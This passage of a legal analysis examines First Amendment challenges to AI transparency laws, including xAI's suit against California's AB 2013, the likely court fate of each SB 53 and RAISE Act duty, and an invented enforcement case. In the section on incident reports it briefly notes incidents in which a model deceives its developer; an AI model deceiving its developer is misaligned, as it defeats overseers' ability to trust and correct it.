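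On free speech, xAI argued that AB 2013 compelled it to speak and discriminated by content and viewpoint, which would call for strict scrutiny. It based the content argument partly on the exemptions, which make a developer's duty to speak depend on the kind of system it makes. The viewpoint argument relied on the legislative history, which described the disclosures as a way to identify and reduce bias, according to the National Law Review. Sokhansanj found the argument about exemptions weak because excusing aircraft and defense systems does not obviously favor any message. He also observed that the statute does not require developers to report on bias.

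In January, xAI also argued, as a fallback, in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law would fail even under a more lenient test. It said consumers care about how well a model performs, not the technical details of its datasets, so only xAI's rivals would benefit. In its free-speech claim, xAI challenged the law only as applied to itself.

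Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. A spokesperson for the state's Justice Department called the ruling a "key win" and promised to keep defending the law, according to CGTN's *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law* (2026).

### Judge Bernal's First Amendment reasoning

Bernal first had to decide whether the summaries were commercial speech. In X's case, the Ninth Circuit had found that content-moderation reports were not, and it applied strict scrutiny. But the same court's 2025 decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* was much better for California. Oregon required drug manufacturers to report how and why they arrived at their prices, and a state agency published the reports except for trade secrets. The Ninth Circuit held that the reports were commercial speech because they gave buyers economic information about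 particular products on the market, even though they proposed no sale.

Bernal reasoned that AB 2013 does the same for AI models. People can use the summaries to decide which model to use or whether to rely on its answers. He distinguished X's case, in which companies had to reveal their views on contested political subjects.

Bernal then rejected the viewpoint claim. xAI had quoted a passage about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" as proof that California wanted to change the output of xAI's models. He pointed out that the words came from the California Labor Federation, which had argued for the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. Nothing in AB 2013 penalizes a developer for using one dataset instead of another. He gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it for medical purposes. Other people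 might avoid a model because they suspect political bias in its data, but in his view consumers are entitled to make that choice.

The statute's text seems to support this. Unlike the categories in X's case, none of AB 2013's topics is a political subject. Disclosing a dataset's owner or collection date can embarrass a company, but it doesn't require the company to take a position on a public controversy.

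Bernal then had to choose which commercial-speech test to apply. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, as the lenient *Zauderer* test requires. But he chose *Central Hudson*, the intermediate test, because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. His order describes xAI as the party that had asked for *Zauderer*, which is odd because that test is the most favorable to California.

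Bernal's reason for not applying *Zauderer* is hard to reconcile with Ninth Circuit precedent. As Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) stressed in a brief supporting California, the Ninth Circuit squarely held in its 2019 decision on cell phone warnings that the lenient test applies even when a disclosure does not correct a deception. However, *Stolfi* had applied *Central Hudson* to Oregon's law, which may explain Bernal's choice.

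Applying *Central Hudson*, Bernal was not persuaded by xAI's suggestion that the summaries might have no value to consumers. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from a description of its training data.

But the judge left open whether the law was properly tailored. Evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help people make important decisions, or that California could have achieved transparency with a narrower law. He also noted that consumers' curiosity alone is generally not a substantial state interest, though the state might still prove it had others. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning under *Central Hudson*, but not the likelihood of success that a preliminary injunction requires. The state's win therefore offers only modest reassurance to an attorney general considering a first case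 under a disclosure law.

xAI's other claims also failed at this stage. The Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and trade secrets can be property, but Bernal found that xAI had not shown that the law would affect any, according to Weld (2026), in *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law*. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains the difficulty: a company could disclose that it filters its data without revealing a secret method of filtering. xAI also called the law too vague to follow, because it does not define "dataset" or fix the level of detail. Bernal answered that the list of topics gives enough guidance and that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

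### xAI's arguments on appeal

xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his court. In May the company told the Ninth Circuit that his ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*.

*Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) sets out xAI's theory in detail. xAI filed it three weeks after losing, to persuade the Supreme Court to review *Stolfi*. xAI starts from the definition of commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction. A state may regulate an advertisement that a company chooses to run, including by making the company add a fact that keeps it from being misleading. But when the company is not advertising, xAI argues, there is no commercial speech to regulate, and an order to publish simply compels speech. On this view *Zauderer* does not apply,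 and neither does *Central Hudson*, which the Supreme Court designed for restrictions on speech, so courts must apply strict scrutiny.

xAI also contends that *Stolfi* has no stopping point, because almost any fact about a company might influence a buyer. Shoppers would like to know how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, for example, and some bank customers might care how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs. The brief calls the court's reasoning circular. Consumers' interest in the information makes the speech commercial, which lowers the level of scrutiny, and the same interest then justifies the law.

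The circularity objection is serious. If a state's goal is transparency, a disclosure law will always advance it, so the intermediate test would block few such laws. xAI cites Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who made a similar point as an appeals judge in the 2014 case on meat labels, though he voted to uphold the labels. California can reply that courts still ask whether a disclosure is factual, burdensome or broader than the goal requires. But those limits would not rule out a question about bankers' hours if a state could find a consumer interest in the answer.

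xAI's best argument for an injunction may be narrower. It complains that Bernal acknowledged that consumer curiosity, the only interest it says California asserted, was not enough, and then denied relief by speculating that the state might later justify the law, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). Because a colorable free-speech claim shifts the burden to the state in the Ninth Circuit, gaps in the evidence should count against California, but Bernal counted them against xAI. The state's best answer is again *Stolfi*. By xAI's own account, the judges there did not demand empirical proof that price reports lower drug prices and accepted that buyers could use the information.

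The company also compares AB 2013 to the law that X defeated, focusing on the two questions about purpose. It can portray these as demands for a company's reasons, like those the court rejected in X's case. But few people would dispute a developer's account of why it removed duplicate files from a dataset, and the court in *Stolfi* had allowed Oregon to demand explanations of prices.

### California and its supporters

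Bonta argued in his July brief that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers choose among models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). He also argued that the law advances an important interest in giving the public this information, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Popular AI reported that his lawyers say the information can help people trace a model's biases or limitations, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

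The argument about bias carries some risk, since xAI says that bias is the viewpoint California is targeting. But a model can be biased in ways unrelated to politics. For example, a medical model might perform poorly on patients who are underrepresented in its training data, and a hospital would want to know that.

In a brief joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology asks the court to go further than Bernal and apply *Zauderer*. The group compares the summaries to ingredient labels and notes that xAI's lawyers made the same comparison in February, when arguing that the data was a trade secret. It also accuses xAI of trimming a quotation. The Supreme Court wrote in 2001 that commercial speech is "usually defined" as speech that only proposes a transaction, and xAI left out "usually".

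The group also answers the claim that xAI has no economic motive to publish. It argues that a food company has no motive to tell shoppers about saturated fat either, and that a disclosure law is useful mainly when the seller would rather keep quiet. This is a good reply to xAI, but it is in tension with the ruling for X, where the lack of an economic motive counted against the state. The brief relies on *Stolfi* to reconcile the two.

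According to the same brief, xAI has stopped arguing that the summaries are non-factual or controversial. If that is correct, much of the company's free-speech case depends on keeping *Zauderer* from applying. It could still argue that the duty is unduly burdensome. Popular AI reports that xAI said in its September reply that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect.

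The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which defends free speech, also supported California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for relaxed review of laws that promote the disclosure of accurate information about commercial products and finds no sign that AB 2013 unduly burdens xAI's speech. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), two AI policy organizations and a group of researchers argued that secret training data can hide "benchmark contamination", in which a model's training data includes the questions used to test it. Buyers who compare test scores could then overestimate the model.

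### The argument on November 18

Popular AI reports that at oral argument, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI's central objection to *Stolfi* raises the same question. AB 2013 makes it harder to answer because the law's twelve topics are a minimum, and a developer cannot tell from the statute what else a complete summary should contain.

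The judge's question is weak evidence of how she will vote. Judges often press the side they expect to support, because they will have to write an opinion that limits what the state can make companies disclose. Based on earlier cases, California could propose that the state may demand facts about a product a company sells, but not the company's opinions on public controversies. That limit would protect AB 2013 and leave the ruling for X intact. It would give less protection to a law that requires companies to predict and explain risks.

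### What the Ninth Circuit could decide

The appeal concerns only a preliminary injunction, so the ruling would not finally settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional. But a published opinion would be binding precedent, so the First Amendment test the court applies matters more to other disclosure laws than whether xAI gets its injunction.

A narrow affirmance would hold that Bernal reasonably found xAI's showing insufficient. The case would return to him, and both sides would gather evidence about whether anyone uses the summaries. Other states could keep their laws but would learn little about how to defend them. If the panel also endorsed *Central Hudson*, that would help future challengers. Transformer notes that even intermediate scrutiny gives companies a stronger basis for suing and possibly delaying legislation. A state would want a record showing who needs each item of information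 and why a smaller request would not be enough.

Affirming the ruling under *Zauderer* would help the states most. Appeals courts can uphold a ruling for a reason the trial judge did not adopt, and the panel could rely directly on the 2019 phone decision. Laws that require disclosure of plain facts about AI products would then be fairly secure in the Ninth Circuit. Laws about catastrophic risk would benefit less. If xAI has in fact conceded that its summaries are uncontroversial, the judges need not explain when a statement about AI becomes controversial, and that question would probably decide a challenge to a safety framework.

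Supporters of AI transparency laws fear a reversal under strict scrutiny. If the panel accepted xAI's narrow definition of commercial speech, the same logic could also constrain financial, environmental, and health and safety disclosures, as Sokhansanj points out. This panel is unlikely to rule that broadly, because three Ninth Circuit judges generally cannot overrule the court's earlier published decisions. They would have to distinguish *Stolfi* and the phone case, perhaps by accepting xAI's argument that Oregon's manufacturers reported to an agency while AI developers must address the public directly. But Oregon's agency then published most of what it received, which weakens the distinction.

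The Supreme Court is not bound by *Stolfi*. An application to put *Stolfi* on hold was still pending there in July 2026, according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. If the justices rejected *Stolfi*'s broad view of commercial speech, California would lose the main precedent behind Bernal's ruling, even if it had already won in the Ninth Circuit.

The panel could also reverse on narrower grounds. It might apply strict scrutiny only to the two questions about purpose, on the theory that they require a company to give its reasons. The other ten topics could stand, so AB 2013 would lose little. That reasoning would be a greater threat to safety framework requirements, because the frameworks consist largely of explanations. Or the panel might apply *Central Hudson* and hold that California failed to carry its burden. The state would then lose this law for a time, but the legislature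 could pass a similar one with better evidence or a shorter list.

xAI could win without a free-speech ruling. Transformer considers xAI's trade-secret and vagueness claims less threatening to other AI transparency laws. A trade-secret ruling would matter less to SB 53 and the RAISE Act because both protect trade secrets, and the legislature could cure vagueness by specifying how much detail the law requires. If the court instead found that xAI faces no credible threat of enforcement, that finding would end the suit and leave the constitutional question for a later plaintiff.

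The Ninth Circuit seems more likely to affirm on some ground than to reverse. *Stolfi* is binding and its facts are similar, AB 2013 avoids the political categories that caused the earlier law to fail in court, and xAI must overturn Judge Bernal's finding that its evidence was inadequate. The main uncertainty is the burden of proof, where his order is vulnerable.

### What developers have published, and whether California has enforced the law

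OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, including public material, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI dates the start of collection to about 2018. xAI has published its own disclosure, which also names broad categories such as public internet data and third-party material.

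These documents help California in court, because it is hard to argue that AB 2013 forces companies to give up valuable secrets when the leading companies it covers have responded with a few general categories. Sokhansanj thought xAI's trade-secret claim would become much weaker if the attorney general accepted summaries like OpenAI's, even implicitly. The same reasoning applies to any claim that the law unduly burdens speech.

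But the attorney general then has a reason not to challenge thin summaries. If he sued OpenAI for saying too little, xAI could tell the Ninth Circuit that the requirement for a "high-level" summary is far more intrusive than the state's lawyers had suggested. If he accepts thin summaries, the law is easier to defend but gives the public less information. For example, an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on a particular drawing learns almost nothing from the words "public internet data".

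Bonta does not appear to have brought a case under AB 2013. Sokhansanj reported no enforcement as of January 2026, and at the end of November Popular AI still described an action over a missing or inadequate summary only as a possibility. The pending appeal may explain this, but so may the law's novelty and its failure to define how much detail a summary needs, which would make many violations hard to prove. No court had blocked the law, so Bonta was free to sue.

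Bonta does not appear to have promised to hold off on enforcing AB 2013. Bernal had ordered the state to address whether it planned any enforcement action, and xAI complained in early March that the state had not given the court or the company an adequate answer, according to *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026). California had agreed to a temporary stay of enforcement when NetChoice renewed its challenge to the Design Code, but it opposed xAI's request for an injunction and won, so Bonta kept the power to enforce AB 2013 throughout the appeal.

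## How each duty in the frontier AI laws would fare in court

An attorney general who sues under SB 53 mainly risks having a court strike down the duties named in the complaint, and some duties are much easier to defend than others. A court would very probably uphold the ban on false statements. The duties to report incidents and to follow a published framework are fairly safe. The duty to publish the framework is the most vulnerable, because it makes a company explain how it thinks about a danger that people disagree about.

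### Three Ninth Circuit cases about product risks

SB 53 requires developers to write about dangers from their own products, so the Ninth Circuit's cases on product warnings matter as much as its social media cases. The government won one of the product warning cases and lost two.

The win came in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019). CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, had challenged a Berkeley, California, ordinance requiring a notice to customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* and upheld the ordinance by two votes to one. The majority found each sentence of the notice true, partly because federal regulators already made manufacturers disclose similar information. Judge Michelle Friedland dissented because she thought customers would conclude from the whole notice that carrying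 a phone in a pocket was unsafe, which Berkeley had not shown. A federal judge blocked the ordinance in 2020 because it conflicted with federal regulation, but that decision left the First Amendment ruling in place.

The two losses involved Proposition 65, a California law that requires businesses to warn people about chemicals the state lists as known to cause cancer. Acrylamide causes cancer in laboratory animals, but scientists disagree about whether eating it in cooked food harms people. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against new lawsuits over missing acrylamide warnings. The judges thought shoppers would misunderstand a statement that the state "knows" the chemical causes cancer. A private group that brings Proposition 65 suits had appealed the injunction, but the attorney general had not.

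The next case, *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), concerned cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate. An agency of the World Health Organization had called glyphosate a probable carcinogen, while the US Environmental Protection Agency had concluded it was unlikely to cause cancer. California offered a softer warning that described the disagreement. Two of the three judges rejected that too, because sellers would still have to deliver a message they disputed on an unresolved scientific question.

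A developer could cite the Proposition 65 cases to argue that the state may not make companies speak about uncertain dangers. But in those cases the state supplied the conclusion, and a weedkiller company could not replace the warning with its own view. Under SB 53, a developer that thinks its models could never help anyone build a weapon may write that. The bill sets no standards for the disclosures and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (September 2025).

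*CTIA* has limits as a precedent for California too. Berkeley's notice reported a federal guideline anyone could look up. There is no comparable official standard for how much help with a virus is too much, so a developer's answer will depend more on judgment.

### Is catastrophic risk a controversial topic?

*Zauderer* covers only uncontroversial disclosures, and people plainly disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. In November 2026, advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). By contrast, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had argued that many of the misuse scenarios developers would have to plan for under SB 53 were "speculative or unrealistic", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*.

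But this dispute is less like the one over abortion in *NIFLA* than it may seem. The state Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 37–0, and even the trade groups that wanted changes told the legislature that they shared its safety goal. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* points out that AI executives themselves increasingly say their technology could threaten humanity. A developer would look awkward calling the subject too controversial to write about after such statements. But the statements don't fully answer a developer's objection, because the right not to speak includes choosing when to speak.

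In *CTIA*, the court considered whether the government was making a company take sides. SB 53 mostly does not do this, because a developer may reach any honest conclusion. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for X is harder for California to distinguish. The court found that even a company with no definition of hate speech would reveal an opinion by saying so, and a developer with no threshold for dangerous capabilities could make the same argument. Catastrophic risk is controversial in the scientific sense of the Proposition 65 cases, but much less so in the political sense of *NIFLA*. *Zauderer* should cover plain facts about a model, but it is uncertain whether it covers estimates of danger.

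### Publishing a safety framework

A challenger would first argue that a framework is not commercial speech, because it proposes no sale and covers the company's whole approach to risk rather than one product. Its likely readers are researchers, journalists and officials. The company must also say in it which capabilities it considers dangerous enough to matter, and that judgment resembles the opinions that the Ninth Circuit would not let California demand from X or from businesses covered by the Design Code. If the judges agreed with the challenger, they would apply strict scrutiny.

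California would reply that a framework describes procedures the company uses to control the quality of something it sells. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit let Oregon make drug companies explain their prices, so a law that requires companies to give reasons can survive a First Amendment challenge. The Fifth Circuit went further in 2023 and treated companies' reasons for buying back their own shares as factual and uncontroversial, although it later threw out the federal disclosure rule on other grounds. Sokhansanj and Arnold list the buyback rule among the disclosure requirements that courts have reviewed under *Zauderer*.

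The drafting history also helps California. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required companies to describe their protocols "in specific detail" and to publish their reasons for releasing any model that posed a catastrophic risk. The legislature dropped both requirements. The only similar duty left is to publish a justification for each material change to the framework. Because that duty directly requires a company to give its reasons, an attorney general would be unwise to base a first case on it.

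The framework duty imposes a modest burden. Anthropic told the legislature that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warns in *AI and the First Amendment* that disclosure mandates may be unconstitutional if their costs make it harder for a company to compete with larger rivals, but the framework duty applies only to large developers.

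If strict scrutiny applied, California could assert a stronger interest than it did against X, since preventing mass deaths is surely compelling. It would have more trouble with tailoring, because a judge could ask why developers must post their frameworks publicly when the state could collect them in confidence. California's best answer is that outside experts can notice weaknesses that a small state office would miss. The September analysis draws a comparison with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. That comparison supports disclosure but doesn't prove that the disclosure has to be public. California would probably lose under strict scrutiny and win under *Zauderer*, so the outcome depends mostly on whether a framework counts as commercial speech.

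### Following the framework

The duty to comply with the framework regulates conduct. Running a test, restricting access to model weights and delaying a release are not speech, so the state may generally require them without satisfying any of the three First Amendment tests.

A developer could reply that the state forced it to write the promise and so cannot punish it for breaking it. But the developer chose what to promise, which weakens that argument. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source sue newspapers that had named him after promising confidentiality, reasoning that the newspapers had imposed the restriction on themselves. Those newspapers had made their promise voluntarily, however, so the precedent fits best when a developer already had a similar framework before SB 53.

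The other reply is that a model's answers are protected speech, so a penalty for removing a safeguard regulates what the model may say. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends the premise. The law professor Peter Salib warns that accepting it would expose AI safety laws to the most demanding constitutional tests, because such laws have to limit outputs. The argument is stronger against a state that dictates safeguards than against one that holds a company to the safeguards it promised. It does not apply when the broken promise concerned security or outside testing.

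### Publishing model reports

The basic part of a transparency report is the disclosure in the law that is safest from a First Amendment challenge. A model's release date and supported languages are facts about a product, and nobody has a serious reason to dispute them. California should win on these disclosures under *Zauderer*, and probably under *Central Hudson*.

Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results. The state has a stronger argument that it is regulating commercial speech here than with frameworks, because each report accompanies a particular model as it goes on the market. A business would use the report to decide whether to build on that model. Some of the content is also plainly factual, such as the model's score on a test and whether outside evaluators took part. A challenger would focus on the conclusion that a score represents an acceptable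 risk, because that is a judgment.

A passage in the September analysis could help California with judges who would limit *Zauderer* to preventing deception. It says existing model cards vary so much in detail that they can create a "false impression" that some models are inherently safer than others. Standardized reports would correct that impression. The passage is weak support, since the analysis gives no evidence that any customer was misled, but it is closer to a consumer-protection purpose than most of SB 53's findings.

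### Confidential risk summaries and incident reports

Confidentiality removes some of the harm of compelled speech, because a developer that sends a summary of its internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services does not have to criticize its own product in front of customers. The July draft would have made companies publish these assessments, and the change to confidential filing improved the provision's chances in court.

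But confidentiality also weakens California's case, because a filing that no customer will see is hard to describe as commercial speech. *Stolfi* is less helpful here because Oregon's agency published most of what it received, and the Ninth Circuit has already held that the First Amendment can apply to confidential reports. California would have to rely on its need for the information in an emergency and on Judge Smith's tentative remark that the government might be able to require reports on some kinds of product risk. The duty's wording helps the state. A developer must summarize "any assessment" of internal risk, which arguably means only an assessment it has already made, whereas the Design Code required businesses to form an opinion for the state.

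Incident reporting duties are safer from First Amendment challenges because the reports describe something that has happened. A report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what occurred, and whether it involved internal use. Manufacturers have long had to tell federal regulators promptly about products that could seriously injure people. Courts are unlikely to endanger that system by ruling that the First Amendment allows a company to withhold information about a death.

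The exception is an incident in which a model deceives its developer. To report such an incident, the developer has to conclude that it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and engineers could honestly disagree about that. The attorney general would have a stronger case against a developer that failed to report an injury.

### False statements and the fraud exception

The First Amendment does not protect fraud. *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003) shows that a state can sue for fraud even where it could not require disclosure. The defendants raised money for a Vietnam veterans' charity and kept 85 cents of every dollar. Illinois's attorney general alleged that they had led donors to believe much more would reach veterans, in one instance 90 percent or more. The Supreme Court had already held in *Riley* that North Carolina could not make fundraisers tell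 donors what percentage of the money they raised went to charity. It unanimously let Illinois's case proceed because the state sought to punish particular lies, not to impose a general duty to speak.

Groups that oppose disclosure laws accept this distinction. FIRE (2026) objects to laws that turn AI developers into "government mouthpieces" but also writes that "fraud is still fraud" whatever tool a person uses.

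SB 53's ban covers more than fraud. In *Madigan*, the Supreme Court stressed that Illinois had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the fundraisers knew their statements were false and meant to mislead donors. SB 53 exempts a statement only if it was reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer can be penalized for an honest but unreasonable statement. Trade groups had asked for an intent requirement. The difference may not matter for advertising and similar product claims, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech even when the seller believes it.

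The First Amendment could matter if an attorney general sued over an executive's essay arguing that fears about AI are overblown. Such an essay contributes to public debate, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court held that speech does not lose protection just because it is false. An attorney general can avoid the problem by suing over concrete claims about tests and safeguards.

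The table compares the duties, assuming that the Ninth Circuit's current precedents remain in place.

| Duty | Challenger's best argument | State's best reply | Closest precedent | Risk to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Compels opinions about a disputed danger outside any sale | The company describes its own procedures and sets its own thresholds | *X Corp.* and the 2024 Design Code ruling; *Stolfi* favors the state | Moderate to high |
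| Publish risk summaries for each model | Compels predictions and judgments | Results concern a specific product that customers can buy | *Stolfi*; the Proposition 65 cases favor the challenger | Moderate |
| Send confidential risk summaries | Compelled speech to the government is still compelled | No public message, and no demand for a new opinion | The 2024 Design Code ruling | Moderate |
| Follow the framework | The state forced the company to write the promise | The penalty is for conduct, and the company chose its terms | *Cohen v. Cowles Media* | Low to moderate |
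| Report critical safety incidents | Classifying an incident takes judgment | The report covers a past event and protects public safety | Product-hazard reporting | Low |
| Publish basic model facts | The state has no need for them | Plain facts about the company's own product | *CTIA* | Very low |
| Make no false statements | Reaches honest mistakes and public debate | The Constitution does not protect fraud or misleading product claims | *Madigan* | Very low for claims about tests; higher for opinions |

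### An invented case: a developer ignores its framework

Suppose Larkspur, an invented developer with $2 billion in revenue, publishes a framework promising that outside biologists will test every new model for its ability to help make weapons. Managers cancel the outside test to meet a launch date. Larkspur releases the model with a report that says the company "completed all evaluations required by our framework" and does not mention outside evaluators. An employee sends the attorney general the emails canceling the test.

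The attorney general could plead that Larkspur violated its own framework, and the emails nearly prove it. Larkspur would argue that the promise was compelled, but the statute required only a description of its approach, and Larkspur chose to promise outside testing. The court could uphold this claim without deciding whether California may require a company to publish a framework at all.

The claim that Larkspur made a false statement about its compliance is even safer. Its managers knew the test had not happened, so the good-faith exemption would not apply. Larkspur would have almost no constitutional defense, because a court could punish a lie in a document the company issued even if it struck down every publication duty.

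A third possible claim is that the transparency report was incomplete because it did not disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. This claim would let Larkspur argue that the state cannot make it publish risk reports at all. The claim also adds little to the other two, so a cautious attorney general might leave it out.

The attorney general could also allege fraud under the Unfair Competition Law. According to AGORA's text of SB 53, the act does not limit remedies under existing law, so the state can plead both. Larkspur would reply that a safety report is not commercial speech. In state court, *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) would count against that argument, because the California Supreme Court treated Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how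 the court counts violations. If the state instead alleged an "unlawful" practice based on SB 53, Larkspur could again raise its defenses to SB 53 itself.

A complaint claiming only that a developer broke a promise, made a false statement or committed fraud would put little of SB 53 at risk, so fear of a First Amendment loss would be a poor reason not to file it. A case against a developer that publishes no framework would be riskier, because the only strong claim rests on the duty in the statute that is most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

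### What Second Circuit law changes for New York

New York would defend the RAISE Act under more favorable precedents. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), the Second Circuit applied *Zauderer* to Vermont's labels for lamps containing mercury, even though the state's aim was to reduce pollution rather than correct deception. New York therefore does not have to relitigate whether *Zauderer* covers disclosures with other aims, the question that led Judge Bernal to choose *Central Hudson* for AB 2013.

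The Second Circuit also seems less willing to treat a disclosure as controversial because of its subject. In *CompassCare v. Hochul* (2025), it let New York require employee handbooks to mention a law protecting workers' reproductive decisions, even though the employers who sued opposed abortion. By that reasoning, an accurate description of a company's safety tests would not be controversial just because people argue about AI.

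*International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996) favors challengers. The Second Circuit blocked Vermont's labeling requirement for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone because the state had relied only on consumers' curiosity. New York can distinguish the case by pointing to the RAISE Act's findings, which cite public safety as well as transparency. No Second Circuit decision settles whether a safety framework is commercial speech, but Judge Cronan's 2026 ruling against X is encouraging for the state.

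Some of New York's additions to SB 53 create further legal risks. New York's act requires frameworks "in detail," the kind of wording that California dropped. Each time the office that administers the act adds a publication requirement, it could prompt a separate challenge.

The amending bill, as printed by the New York State Assembly (2026), also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. If a court treated a model as speech, the developer could call this requirement a license to speak, which the First Amendment rarely permits. The state would answer that the statement covers ownership and contact details, like an ordinary business registration, and that the act gives the office no express power to reject a statement because of a model's output. The state's argument is stronger. Overall, the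 RAISE Act is probably somewhat safer than SB 53, because its advantage in precedent outweighs the added risk in its text.

In a case like Larkspur's, New York's attorney general could also sue under the state's consumer-protection statute, which the state recently widened. In *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*, Hinshaw expects considerable enforcement under that statute. A claim under it over a false safety report would not depend on the RAISE Act's validity.

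### Could part of the law survive?

Both statutes have severability clauses, and state law governs how courts apply them. California courts will generally remove an invalid provision if the rest is still grammatical, still works, and would have been enacted without it. New York courts similarly ask whether the legislature would have wanted to keep the rest.

Most of SB 53 would survive in court. Incident reporting and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk do not depend on the framework. The framework duties are harder to separate from one another, because a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A judge could remove the publication requirement and still require the company to follow its unpublished framework. The attorney general would then need a subpoena or a whistleblower to learn what it contained.

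If a court also struck down the duty to write a framework, the state could argue that developers must still obey frameworks they adopted voluntarily. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whether or not the law required them. But developers could escape that duty by withdrawing their frameworks. The legislature did not want that result, so a court might refuse to sever the duty to write a framework from the duty to follow it.

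If a court blocks the framework requirement, it could also block other provisions, just as the court that blocked the Design Code's risk reports also blocked its notice-and-cure period. The risk summaries for each model are the most likely to be blocked, because they cover assessments made under the framework and would have little to summarize without one.

### Published opinion and the absence of a challenge

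Lawyers seem to have published little that tests SB 53 or the RAISE Act duty by duty. Sokhansanj and Arnold come closest. They advise legislators to require facts instead of judgments, connect disclosures to products, and avoid making businesses adopt the government's framing of contested issues. SB 53 follows the third recommendation fairly well but the first only in part. The law firm Akerman loosely compares Illinois's version to federal securities law because it makes companies disclose information without letting the state decide which models are good or bad. LawAI, a research institute, says SB 53's redaction right works as a "safety valve" against trade-secret claims.

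Critics have focused on other laws or other legal theories. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* said that two California laws requiring disclosures that the government drafts might face compelled-speech suits. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argued against AI proposals in California and New York based on the constitutional limits on burdening trade between states. The federal government has at least taken up the compelled-speech theory, since President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

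No company appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 on First Amendment grounds as of early December 2026. One likely reason is that the largest developers already published frameworks and have little to gain from suing over them. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI later asked California to strengthen it. xAI did sue over AB 2013 and, according to R Street's *AI, free speech, and America’s real advantage over China*, over a Colorado law that it said pressured developers to alter their training. Companies that dislike these laws can also wait to see whether xAI wins a precedent they can use.

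That lack of lawsuits gives California's attorney general more reason to be cautious, because a first penalty case might well prompt a First Amendment challenge.

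## State laws whose enforcement was contested or delayed by lawsuits

Companies have sued over new disclosure or AI laws in New York, California and Colorado, and in each state at least part of the law started late. A delay is evidence of the enforcer's caution only if the enforcer could have gone ahead, so a court-ordered delay is not evidence of caution. If the enforcer agreed to the delay with the plaintiff or chose it alone, whether it shows caution depends on the reason.

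### New York's label for algorithmic prices

New York enacted the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act on May 9, 2025, as part of its budget bill. The act applies to businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price. According to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*, these businesses must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The state dictates the exact wording, but the label is one sentence stating a fact the seller knows.

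The National Retail Federation, the largest retail trade association, sued Attorney General Letitia James on July 2, 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction. Its *Complaint* (2025) called the label a "misleading and controverted government-scripted opinion". The federation argued that New York had no evidence that algorithmic pricing itself harms consumers, that existing law already prohibits price gouging and discrimination, and that the act exempted large sectors of the economy for no stated reason. The US Chamber of Commerce filed a brief on the retailers' side, according to Mass Market Retailers' *Court dismisses NRF challenge to algorithmic pricing disclosure*.

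James's office did not enforce the label requirement while the suit was pending. *Now Enforceable in New York*, by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes this as a stay of enforcement that lasted until the case ended. The parties most likely agreed to the pause, because the judge never found that the retailers were entitled to an injunction. During the pause, James asked the court to dismiss the case.

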